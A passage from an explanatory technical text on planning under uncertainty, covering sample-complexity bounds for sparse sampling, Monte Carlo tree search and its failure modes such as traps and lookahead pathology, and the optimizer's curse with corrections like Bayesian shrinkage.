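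Sampling successor states does not help with a large number of actions, because the algorithm still tries every action at every node. In *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules*, Lang and Toussaint (2010) worked with a simulated robot arm that could manipulate many different objects. They note that growing full look-ahead trees in such a setting can take an overwhelming amount of computation to choose just one action.

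### A reward hidden in a tree

Part of this computation is unavoidable. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a problem whose states form a binary tree *H* levels deep. At each state the agent goes left or right, and that choice alone determines the next state. One of the 2^*H* leaves, picked at random, gives a reward of *R*, and no other state gives any reward. The agent can call the simulator on any leaf, but finding no reward there rules out only that leaf.

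In their proof, the hidden reward is worth about ε at the root. The argument is easier to make rigorous with a slightly shallower tree, in which the reward is worth at least 4ε after discounting. An agent whose expected loss is at most ε must then collect the reward with probability at least 3/4, so its first step must be correct at least that often. A guess is correct half the time, and checking *q* of the 2^*H* leaves before moving raises that chance to at most 1/2 + *q*/2^*H*. The agent therefore has to check at least a quarter of the leaves.

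With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, a tolerated loss of 0.01 allows a tree 30 levels deep, and the agent needs about 270 million calls. A tolerated loss of 0.001 allows 52 levels and requires about 10¹⁵ calls. No algorithm can avoid this, however it chooses its draws, because nothing at the upper levels of the tree gives any clue to where the reward is. Most real problems do give clues, and the next section covers algorithms that use them.

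This result requires far fewer calls than sparse sampling makes. For a tolerated loss of 1, as in the earlier example, the tree proves nothing, because the hidden reward is worth at most 1. If the special leaf paid 1 at every later step, the tree could be 8 levels deep and the argument would show that 64 calls are necessary, compared with the 10⁸⁷² that sparse sampling makes.

The two bounds also grow differently as the allowed error ε shrinks. The depth of the tree is proportional to the logarithm of 1/ε, so 2^*H* grows as a fixed power of 1/ε, about the 6.6th power when γ is 0.9. The bound for sparse sampling grows faster than any fixed power. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, explain that this is because each level multiplies the work by a factor on the order of 1/ε², and the number of levels grows with the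 logarithm of 1/ε. Kearns and colleagues left open whether the work of some other algorithm could grow only as a fixed power of 1/ε.

### Later bounds

If each action has a limited number of successors, the number of samples that sparse sampling itself needs grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, according to *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020). That power can still be high: in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (2026, first published in 2016), Grill, Valko and Munos cite a bound for uniform sampling of about the 15th power of 1/ε for two actions, two successors per action and a discount factor of 0.9. Their algorithm, TrailBlazer, lowers this to about the 13th power.

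TrailBlazer's larger gains come in easier problems. When there is only one action, plain rollouts need on the order of 1/ε² draws, but sparse sampling still draws *C* successors at every node. TrailBlazer behaves exactly like plain averaging in that case. It also needs only about 1/ε² draws, even with infinitely many successors, if the best action beats the others by some fixed margin at every state that a near-optimal policy reaches. Its inventors call it numerically efficient, but the 2020 paper on gap-dependent planning lists it among algorithms that have good bounds but are inefficient to run.

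In their paper on entropy regularization, Grill, Domingues and colleagues change the problem by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. This replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth function, so small errors in the estimates have less effect. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ draws in any such problem. However, the agent is then maximizing a somewhat different quantity from expected utility.

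*Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (Beck, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) answered the original question. Its algorithm's runtime grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε for a finite number of actions and any number of states, without a bonus for randomness. The algorithm writes the value of looking *n* steps ahead as the value of looking only at the immediate reward, plus the change from looking one step further, plus the change from the step after that, and so on. Discounting makes the later changes small, so a few draws are enough to estimate them. The algorithm can then spend most of its draws on shallow estimates, which take little compute, and few on deep ones. *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to infinitely many actions, again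 with a bonus for randomness, but the fastest version of its algorithm could become unstable as the number of steps grew.

Even a fixed power can require far too many draws. Beck and colleagues warn that theirs may grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so the method may be impractical. For two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem requires at least 1,600 times as many draws for each further step of depth. Keeping the loss below 1 in the earlier example would require action values accurate to about 0.05. A search that ignores everything beyond its horizon needs at least 50 steps to guarantee that accuracy. The largest batch alone would then contain 1,600⁵⁰ draws, or about 10¹⁶⁰.

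## Directing the search towards promising branches

Sparse sampling draws the same number of successors for every action, including actions that have turned out badly in every draw so far. An agent can often save work by trying each action a few times and then running most of its simulations on the ones that look best. However, it can miss the best action if that action's first few simulations turn out badly.

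### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is a family of algorithms that grow a tree unevenly, one simulation at a time. The most widely used is UCT, short for "Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. Each simulation starts from the present state and has three steps:

1. **Selection.** The agent moves down the tree it has built so far, picking an action at each state by the formula below. After each action, the simulator returns a random successor.
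2. **Evaluation.** When the agent reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds the state and estimates its value. It can use a random rollout, a hand-written evaluation or a learned one.
3. **Update.** The agent includes the result in the average for every state and action along the path.

At a state *s*, the agent selects the action *a* with the highest score

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)).

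Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average result of the action so far, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all actions at that state. The agent always tries untried actions first. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials. It shrinks each time the agent tries the action and grows slowly while the agent tries others. A larger constant *c* spreads the simulations more evenly.

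Suppose a firm owns a patent. It can sell the patent now, which is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, or keep it for a year. If it keeps it, it can then license the patent, which is worth 1, or make the product itself, which is worth 0. Backward induction shows at once that keeping the patent is worth 1. With *c* = 1 and some bad luck, UCT proceeds as follows:

| Simulation | Score for selling | Score for keeping | Path simulated | Result |
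|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | sell | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | untried | keep, make the product | 0 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.83 | sell | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.05 | sell | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.18 | sell | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 1.27 | keep, make the product | 0 |
| 7 | 1.27 | 0.95 | sell | 0.6 |
| 13 | 1.10 | 1.11 | keep, license | 1 |

In simulation 2, the random rollout picks the worse of the two later choices. In simulation 6, both later choices are still untried in the tree, and the search happens to pick the worse one again. It sells in simulations 7 to 12. In simulation 13, it returns to keeping the patent and tries licensing, the only untried choice left. It makes the same choices in simulations 14 to 16, and the average for keeping rises to 4/6, or 0.67.

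If the search stops there, keeping has the higher average but selling has 10 visits to keeping's 6, so the decision depends on which measure the firm uses. Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that nobody properly specified this last step of UCT, and that some programs use the average and others use the number of visits.

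Because the logarithm in the bonus grows without limit, the search eventually returns to every action. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT converges on the best action when the horizon is finite or the agent discounts the future, and they found it much more efficient than its alternatives in several test problems. But the logarithm grows so slowly that returning to an action can take a very long time. With *c* = 0.2 instead of 1, the firm would run nearly 10,000 simulations before it tried keeping the patent a second time. If that trial also went badly, the third would come after about 66 million simulations.

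Feldman and Domshlak argue that the UCT formula solves a different problem from the agent's. The formula comes from the theory of bandits, in which a gambler loses money on every bad pull of a slot machine while working out which machine is best. A planning agent loses nothing in a bad simulation, and only its final choice counts. For a single decision, the chance of a wrong final choice falls exponentially with the number of trials if the agent tries the actions in turn, but only as a power of that number if it uses the UCT formula.

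In a tree, spreading the trials evenly is not enough, because simulations of a later state have to find the best action there and also estimate that action's value so that the agent can compare its earlier options. Feldman and Domshlak's algorithm, BRUE, uses different parts of each simulation for these two tasks. It restores the exponential rate in trees with a finite number of states, and it compared well with the leading algorithms in their tests.

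An agent may have too few simulations to look far ahead, however it divides them. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a version of UCT to approximate expected utility for agents exploring a 10-by-10 maze. Each decision used 600 simulations, a horizon of six steps and a discount factor of 0.99, which puts 94% of the total weight on rewards after the sixth step. One type of agent guessed where the reward was and planned as if the guess were true. When the guessed location was more than six steps away, the agent could not plan a useful route.

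### Admitting successors gradually

UCT needs to visit the same states repeatedly, so it fails when an action can lead to a huge number of successors. If every draw gives a new state, each simulation adds another branch just below the root, and the tree never gets deeper.

Progressive widening solves this by limiting the number of branches at a node and raising the limit as visits accumulate. According to *A0C* (2018), Rémi Coulom introduced the method for actions in 2007. A common limit is *kN*^α, where *N* is the number of visits to the node and *k* and α are constants that the user sets. With *k* = 1 and α = 0.5, a node has up to 10 branches after 100 visits and up to 100 after 10,000.

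Double progressive widening also limits the number of successors for each action. Once an action reaches this limit, the agent stops calling the simulator there and picks a stored successor with probability proportional to how often the simulator has generated it (*Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, 2017). *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) reports that this improves play in games with many chance events.

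The agent then has far fewer independent draws than visits. Suppose no two successors of an action are alike and 1% of them are disasters. After 10,000 visits with the limit above, the agent has drawn only 100 successors, and there is a 37% chance that none is a disaster. The other 9,900 visits improve the value estimates for the stored successors but don't make the sample more likely to include a disaster.

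*Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) makes three other criticisms of progressive widening for actions. The method lacks the guarantees that UCT has for a fixed set of actions, it ignores the rewards seen so far when deciding whether to add an action, and the usual limits make the tree branch so fast near the root that much of the search stays there.

### Learned proposals

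If the agent can look at only a few actions, it helps to start with good ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) and its successor AlphaZero (2017) used a neural network for this. The network gives each action a prior weight *P*, and the search selects the action with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (*n* + 1),

where *N* is the number of visits to the state and *n* the number of times the search has tried the action. A second output of the network supplies the leaf values. MuZero (2019) also learned its own model of how the game continues, so it could search without a simulator that contained the rules.

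The prior weight strongly affects how soon the search tries an action. Suppose *c* is 2, one action has an average of 0.6, and a second action counts as zero until the search tries it. If the second action has a prior weight of 0.5, the search first tries it after about two simulations of the first action. If its weight is 0.01, the search first tries it after about 1,100. A short search can therefore miss a good action that the network underrates.

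Recent systems apply the same approach to tasks where, unlike in board games, nobody can write down the rules. In *WorldPlanner* (2025), a robot searches with a learned visual model of its surroundings. Each branch is a short movement generated by a learned policy, and the user sets how many movements the search considers at each state. The search cannot consider movements that the policy never generates.

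A language model can also supply the successor states. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), the agent gives a language model the current state, a candidate action and the rules worked out so far, and the model describes the next state and the reward. Repeating the query may produce a different successor, but how often each successor appears depends on how likely the model is to generate it, which need not match its real probability.

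Calling a language model at every step also takes a lot of computation. A search with 1,000 simulations of ten steps each would need up to 10,000 calls for one decision. *GATS* (2026) reduces the number of calls by trying three layers of models, starting with the one that needs the least computation, until one gives a confident prediction. It uses the language model mainly to set up the transition model in advance. Each prediction has a confidence score. Since actions in this planner have fixed effects, the score measures uncertainty about the model and cannot serve as the probability of a chance event.

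*CASSANDRA* (2026) models chance directly and measures the error of its predictions in a business simulation. On quantities that vary at random, its two versions had typical errors of about 0.25, compared with 0.52 for WALL-E, an earlier model based on a language model. They took under 10 seconds, while WALL-E took 222. WALL-E did better on quantities that follow fixed rules, with an error of 0.08 compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two versions of CASSANDRA. These are errors in predicting the next state, so they don't show how much the agent's decisions improve. A model with a low typical error can also give a rare disaster the wrong probability.

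*CASSANDRA* also simplifies the tree by making each node stand for a sequence of actions and cover all the states that sequence might lead to, so successors don't need separate branches. The agent plans again after every real action, but within a plan its next action cannot depend on what happens. Such a search would reject the test in the first section's example. It would value the test at 4 instead of 10.93, because the best fixed plan that includes buying the test is to play safe afterwards whatever the result.

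### Shallow traps

The patent example showed how a search can neglect a good action after two unlucky trials. A search can also overrate a losing action because only one line of play refutes it. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied this error in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. They define a trap as a position, reached by a bad move, from which the opponent can force a win. The trap's level is the length of the forced win, counting each player's moves separately, so the win in a level-3 trap takes three moves.

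One study examined positions from 200 grandmaster games and 200 partly random ones. In about 12% of the positions reached after 47 moves of the grandmaster games, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less. In the partly random games, the figure was as high as 15%.

They then compared UCT's estimates for the trap moves with its estimates for the moves it rated best. A certain loss should score −1 and a certain win +1. The results for one position at each level were:

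| Level of trap | UCT's best move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT examined as many positions as an exhaustive search needs to find the forced win, but at levels 5 and 7 it could barely distinguish a lost position from the best one available.

Too few visits to the bad move cannot fully explain the failure. When Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap and gave it ten times the effort of the exhaustive search, its estimate reached −1 at level 3 but stayed above −0.15 at level 5. At level 7, it found the forced win in only some runs. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the end of the forced win. It also averages the winning reply with the harmless ones, which biases its estimate, as the next section explains.

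These results help explain why early versions of UCT did well at Go and badly at chess. A Go player wins by accumulating territory, so a game that is going well rarely ends within a few moves, whereas one overlooked attack on the king can end a chess game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) found that even with a good evaluation function, UCT played chess worse than a shallow exhaustive search. It also found that traps that do not lose the game outright are common even in games between grandmasters. In Mancala, a game of moving seeds between pits, both kinds of search do well, according to *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*. AlphaZero later reached the top level in chess with a search from the same family as UCT, but it used learned leaf values and prior weights to guide the search.

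### The worst case

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree on which UCT fails badly. At each of *D* steps, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of (*D* − 1)/*D*, stopping at the second gives (*D* − 2)/*D*, and so on down to zero at the last. Continuing at every step gives the highest reward, 1.

Until the search finds that reward, stopping at any step gives a reward at least 1/*D* higher than the average of those found further along. UCT continues only when its bonus for continuing makes up this difference. In the version that Coquelin and Munos analyse, this bonus is √(2 ln *n*/*m*), where *n* is the number of visits to the current node and *m* the number to the next one. For the bonus to be at least 1/*D*, *n* must be at least *e*^(*m*/(2*D*²)). The same condition applies at every step, so the required number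 of visits grows as a tower of exponentials.

With *D* = 16, the search must visit the node two steps along at least 8,192 times before it first finds the reward. That requires at least *e*^(8,192/512) visits (about 8.9 million) to the node one step along, and at least *e*^(8.9 million/512) visits (more than 10^7,500) to the root. A full tree of 16 two-way choices has only 65,536 paths, so an exhaustive search would finish almost instantly.

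Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof for rewards between 0 and 1 and showed that UCT's worst case still grows as a tower of exponentials. They also extended the argument to AlphaZero's formula. If the prior gives both actions equal weight and *c* is 4, their bound for 20 steps is 2^256 simulations, or about 10⁷⁷. The proofs assume that the search can revisit endings. A program that never did so would avoid this worst case in this tree, but not in a version of the tree without endings.

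The tree is artificial, but UCT has trouble with much smaller trees of this kind. In experiments in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021), UCT began to choose the misleading early rewards at a depth of 10.

A larger bonus near the root prevents the disaster. Coquelin and Munos give a modified formula whose worst case grows only exponentially with depth. But with this formula, the agent samples the two actions at the root almost equally for a long time, even if every outcome below one is worth 0 and every outcome below the other is worth 1. The larger bonus therefore protects against misleading trees but loses much of the benefit of a directed search in easy ones.

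### When more search makes decisions worse

In these examples UCT needs too many simulations, but it would eventually find the right answer. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether extra simulations can make UCT's decisions worse. Researchers in the 1980s had found that exhaustive search can make worse decisions when it searches deeper in board-splitting games, the kind of game in which Abramson's expected-outcome values failed. They called this effect lookahead pathology.

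Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of games in which every position is a win for one player or the other under perfect play. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves them losing. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move gives up the win with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at 1, every winning position has exactly one correct move.

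To see whether real games look like this, they sampled chess positions 10 and 36 moves into the game, about 20,000 for each combination of depth and style of play. They used the chess program Stockfish, searching 20 moves deep, to judge which side was winning and which moves changed that. About 40 to 50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9. At move 36, most positions had a rate above 0.9 or below 0.1. The method has no category for draws, so in a level position a slightly inferior move can count as throwing away a win. The true share of positions with only one good move may therefore be lower.

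Their Theorem 1 covers games with a critical rate of 1. It states that UCT with a budget of *N* nodes shows lookahead pathology if

*c* ≥ √(*N*³/(2 ln *N*)),

even if it knows the true value of every position it evaluates. With *c* this large, the bonus outweighs any difference in the averages, so the search fills in the tree level by level.

The values of the right move and a wrong one then become hard to tell apart. Suppose every position has two moves, and the agent is winning in 100% of positions immediately after the right move and 0% immediately after the wrong one. One level further down, the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves at each level, and most positions in a full tree are at the deepest levels. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average values of the two moves differ by 0.43 when the search has examined 7 positions below each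 move, but by only 0.01 when it has examined 1,023. A difference that small can depend on which positions the search reached on its last, unfinished level.

The theorem has little direct bearing on practice. For 1,000 nodes, it requires *c* to be about 8,500, while Aslanides and colleagues give √2 as the usual setting and Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 in chess. The evidence that pathology could affect a real search comes from the experiments.

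Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, with a maximum depth of 50 moves. They varied the critical rate, the number of moves per position, the source of the leaf values and *c*. They drew the leaf values at random from the scores that Stockfish gives to winning or losing chess positions without looking ahead. They ran UCT for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations per decision, and compared its accuracy at each budget with its accuracy after 10 simulations.

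At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every combination of the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and *c* was high, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. At a rate of 1, the effect persisted in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep, and with leaf values based on Othello. Exhaustive search also showed the effect, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. In the older board-splitting games, which had to be small enough to fit in memory, UCT showed little or no pathology.

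Deeper search has nevertheless been very successful in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite it as a key reason for the strength of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To explain this success, they cite a 2010 finding by Dana Nau and colleagues that pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, when the evaluation function can take only a few values, and when neighbouring positions have unrelated values. In most real games, a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions, so deeper positions still carry information about the move that led to them. Earlier work with artificial games had shown that this similarity is enough to remove the pathology from exhaustive search. Nau and colleagues still found pathology in parts of chess and in some variants of Kalah, a form of Mancala.

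The artificial games also make deeper search less useful than usual. Their leaf values are just as unreliable 30 moves down as near the root, and few simulations reach the end of the game. In a real game, a deeper search often reaches a capture or a checkmate that settles the value of the line. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT shows pathology in real applications. They recommend that users run the search with several budgets and plot the results before relying on it.

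## Why the option that looks best is overvalued

Whichever search an agent uses, it usually ends by choosing the option with the highest estimate. That option may rank first because it is good, or because the errors in its estimate happened to be favourable. On average it is therefore worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Builders who bid for contracts know a similar effect, in which the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

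### A single choice

The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. The estimate for the best option is correct on average. The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value, which is at least as high as the true value of the option the agent picked. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which works for error distributions of any shape, whether or not the errors are independent.

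With two options, the higher estimate equals the average of the two estimates plus half the gap between them. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005) point out in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* that the estimated average is unbiased, so all the bias in the higher estimate comes from the gap. If the two options are equally good, the true gap is zero, but random errors almost always make one look better.

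Smith and Winkler calculated the size of the effect for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1:

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If 30 options are equally good, the one that looks best is overestimated by about 2 standard deviations of the estimation error on average, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation, so if that is 100, the better-looking of two equally good options is overestimated by an average of 56.

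In these cases the agent's choice loses nothing, because all the options are worth the same. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, stresses that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad decision. If the options differ, the agent can also pick the wrong one. For example, if three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time. Its highest estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 more than the best option is worth. It also loses about 0.32 on average by sometimes picking one of the others, so the chosen option is worth 0.54 less than its estimate on average. The 2006 paper gave this shortfall as only 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. If the values are 3 apart instead of 1, the agent picks the best option 98% of the time and the shortfall is 0.07.

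Errors that the options share cause less overestimation. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overestimated by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero. In Smith and Winkler's example, a company compares ways to develop an oil field. All its estimates depend on the same guess about how much oil there is, so an error in that guess tends to move them up or down together.

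### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent would have expected before making it. Suppose the agent thinks that options of this kind have true values with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that its estimate has an error with standard deviation σ. If both distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is

μ + *w* × (estimate − μ), where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

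The correction moves every estimate towards μ, and moves noisy ones further. More random draws reduce σ, so the estimate then shrinks less.

Suppose a retailer is choosing between two sites for a shop. Its shops earn 100 a year on average, in thousands, with a standard deviation of 30. It estimates that site A would earn 200 and site B 160. The figure for A comes from a few days of counting passers-by and has an error with a standard deviation of 60. The figure for B comes from a longer study, and its standard deviation is 30. The weights are 900/(900 + 3,600) = 0.2 for A and 900/(900 + 900) = 0.5 for B, so the corrected estimates are

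A: 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 120

B: 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 130

and the retailer should choose B. If both estimates had been as reliable as B's, A would have come to 150 and stayed ahead. When the options have the same prior and the same amount of noise, shrinkage never changes their order and only lowers the agent's expectations.

Each option's corrected estimate is its expected true value given everything the agent has observed. Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate uses no further information, so the choice introduces no bias if the prior and the error sizes are right.

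Differences in how reliable the estimates are matter more when there are many options. Suppose ten sites would each earn 100 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 10, while ten others would each earn 90 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 30. The highest estimate among the better sites averages 115, and the highest among the worse sites averages 136. A retailer that picks the site with the highest estimate will usually get one of the worse sites. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu on this kind of predictable mistake. The commenter worries that donors to charity make it when they compare causes with very different amounts of uncertainty.

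Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because the agent may have no way to obtain the prior. If there are many similar options, the agent can estimate the prior from its estimates of their values. Suppose the retailer's past estimates had a standard deviation of 50 across sites, and it knows that their errors had a standard deviation of 40. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so the true values have a variance of 2,500 − 1,600 = 900 and a standard deviation of 30. The agent has no such group of estimates for a decision unlike any it has faced before.

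Ben-Haim describes an alternative that needs no prior. The agent sets the lowest result it would accept. Each option's margin is the number of typical errors by which its estimate could be too high before the result fell below that minimum, and the agent picks the option with the largest margin. If the retailer needs at least 80, site A has a margin of (200 − 80)/60 = 2 and site B has a margin of (160 − 80)/30 = 2.7, so B is safer. If the retailer needs at least 130, the margins are 1.2 and 1, so A is safer. The choice depends on the minimum, which the agent must justify in some other way, and the margin is not an estimate of expected utility.

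### Two levels of choice

In a tree, the agent takes the highest estimate at every decision node, and each time it does so it can add to the bias. The workshop from the section on random sampling, whose owner draws three successors for each action, shows how this works. With two months to go, running a worn machine is really worth 1.45 and servicing it is worth 1.4. The estimate for servicing is exact, but the estimate for running depends on how many of the three draws are breakdowns:

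| Breakdowns in three draws | Probability | Estimate for running | Higher of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The estimate for running the machine averages 1.45, which is correct, but the higher of the estimates for running and servicing it averages 1.54. A lucky sample raises the value of the node to 1.9, while an unlucky one cannot lower it below 1.4, because the owner would then plan to service the machine.

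This bias of 0.09 carries over into the first month's estimate. Running the machine now leads to a worn machine half the time, so the estimate for running now is too high by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.09, or about 0.04. If the owner drew a thousand successors for the first month but still only three for each of those in the second, the estimate would settle at 2.10 instead of the correct 2.06. To remove the bias, the owner needs more draws in the second month.

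The owner again takes the higher estimate. Servicing now is worth 2.21, and its estimate is exact. With three draws at each level, the estimate for running is higher than 2.21 about 27% of the time, and the owner makes the wrong choice. The higher of the two estimates averages 2.24, although no plan is worth more than 2.21.

Rogard and colleagues describe the same problem in a study of two methods of teaching mathematics. A government wants to know how well pupils would do if every school district used whichever method worked better there. Suppose the methods are equally good everywhere, and the error in each method's average score in each district has a standard deviation of 5 points. The higher score in each district is then 2.8 points too high on average. Averaging over 1,000 districts leaves the national estimate 2.8 points too high but reduces its random variation to about 0.13 points,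 so the estimate looks very precise despite its large bias.

They tested two corrections in simulations with 20 groups and three observations of each option. One was Bayesian shrinkage. The other was the bootstrap, which simulates new data as if the estimates were the true values, measures how much choosing the highest estimate adds on average, and subtracts that amount. The two methods had similar biases, never larger than that of the uncorrected estimate, but these biases still grew as the data became noisier.

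In a deeper tree, the biases add up. Suppose two actions are equally good at every node, and sampling at each level gives each action's estimate a new, independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the agent draws enough successors for the errors from lower levels to average out. Without discounting, each level then adds about 0.56 to the overestimate at the root, for a total of 5.6 in a tree ten levels deep. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces the contributions from deeper levels, so the total is 3.7 for ten levels and never exceeds 5.6, however deep the tree.

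This bias can affect the decision at the root because it is larger for actions that leave more choices open. Suppose one action has a certain value of 1, and another leads to a choice between ten options that are each worth 0 but whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will value the second action at 1.54 on average, and will usually prefer it. Keeping options open can be valuable, but a noisy search assigns it value even when none of the options is worth having.

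### Averages that err downwards

UCT, the search described in the previous section, has a different bias because it updates its tree with averages rather than the highest estimate. Each node's average covers every simulation that passed through it, including those that went on to try a poor action. Suppose a later state offers one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and the search has tried the good one eight times and the bad one twice. The state is worth 1, but UCT's average is 0.8. This error shrinks as the search concentrates on the good action, but that can take a long time.

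When the opponent chooses the next move, the error is reversed, and averaging overvalues the position. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies. One wins for the opponent, and the other 29 lead to level games worth 0. The position is worth −1 to the player, but if the search has tried each reply equally often, the average is −0.03. This helps explain why UCT hardly distinguished traps from good moves in the chess experiments of Ramanujan and colleagues.

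An agent that averages its simulations therefore undervalues its own later choices, and one that takes the highest estimate overvalues them. Feldman and Domshlak's algorithm, BRUE, limits both errors by choosing a plan with one set of simulations and measuring it with new ones. Each simulation picks random actions up to a certain step, then follows the actions with the highest estimates so far. BRUE then updates only the estimate for the last random action. Each update uses a new trial of that action followed by the current best plan, so the lucky draws that made a plan look good do not also inflate its measured value.

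The current best plan may still be a poor one, especially early in the search, so BRUE's estimates above the last level of choice tend to be too low. In the patent example from the previous section, suppose the first trial of keeping the patent came before the search had tried licensing it and gave 0, and the next nine trials each gave 1. The average is 0.9, but the correct value is 1. A variant called BRUE(α) averages only the most recent fraction α of the results. With α = 0.9, it drops the first trial and gets 1. Dropping results reduces the bias but increases random error, because the agent has fewer results to average.

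BRUE's accuracy also has a drawback, which is that each simulation updates only one estimate. Feldman and Domshlak's bound on its chance of a wrong final choice is also uninformative until the search has run a very large number of simulations. That number rises steeply with the horizon. It also rises as the problem's least likely outcome becomes rarer and as the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks.

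### Plans fitted to a sample of scenarios

Engineers and financial planners often use stochastic programming to choose a whole plan at once. They draw a scenario tree of possible sequences of outside events and their probabilities, attach a decision to each point in the tree, and have a computer search for the combination of decisions with the highest average result. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Lazy Planning under Uncertainty by Optimizing Decisions on an Ensemble*, illustrate this with a robot in a corridor. The robot starts at cell 2 and has three moves. At each move it goes one cell left or right, and chance then shifts it one cell left, one cell right or not at all, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. It earns 5 for reaching cell 6 and 1 for reaching cell 0, with a discount factor of 0.9.

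Even this small tree has 13 decision points with two actions each, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 plans. When the tree includes every possible event, the best plan has an exact expected utility of 1.50. In larger problems, the planner can use only a sample of events, so the value it calculates for each plan is a noisy estimate. It then picks the plan with the highest of a huge number of these estimates, so its choice is partly fitted to chance features of the sample.

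The safe and risky options from the first section are enough to show how large the effect can be. The safe option is worth 5 and the risky one, with its 1% chance of disaster, is worth 1.88. The agent draws some outcomes of the risky option and takes whichever option has the higher average:

| Outcomes drawn | Average estimate for the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
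| 10 | 11.33 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 7.56 | 3.86 |
| 1,000 | 5.23 | 4.60 |

The best achievable value is 5, which the estimates approach from above and the true values approach from below. *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) uses this pattern to test plans. A planner solves the problem on several separate samples and averages the optimal values. On average, the result is at least as high as the best achievable value. The planner then runs one plan on new scenarios that were not used to choose it. The plan's average value in these scenarios is an unbiased estimate of its true value, which cannot exceed the best achievable value. The gap between the two averages is therefore an estimated limit on how much better another plan could be.

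With ten outcomes per sample, the optimal values average 11.33. If the agent has chosen the risky option, a large fresh sample gives an estimate of about 1.88. The gap of 9.45 is a sign that the plan may be poor, although the true loss is only 3.12. The fresh test takes little computation because the agent evaluates only one plan. The agent must not try many plans on the same fresh scenarios and keep the best result, because that would bring back the optimizer's curse.

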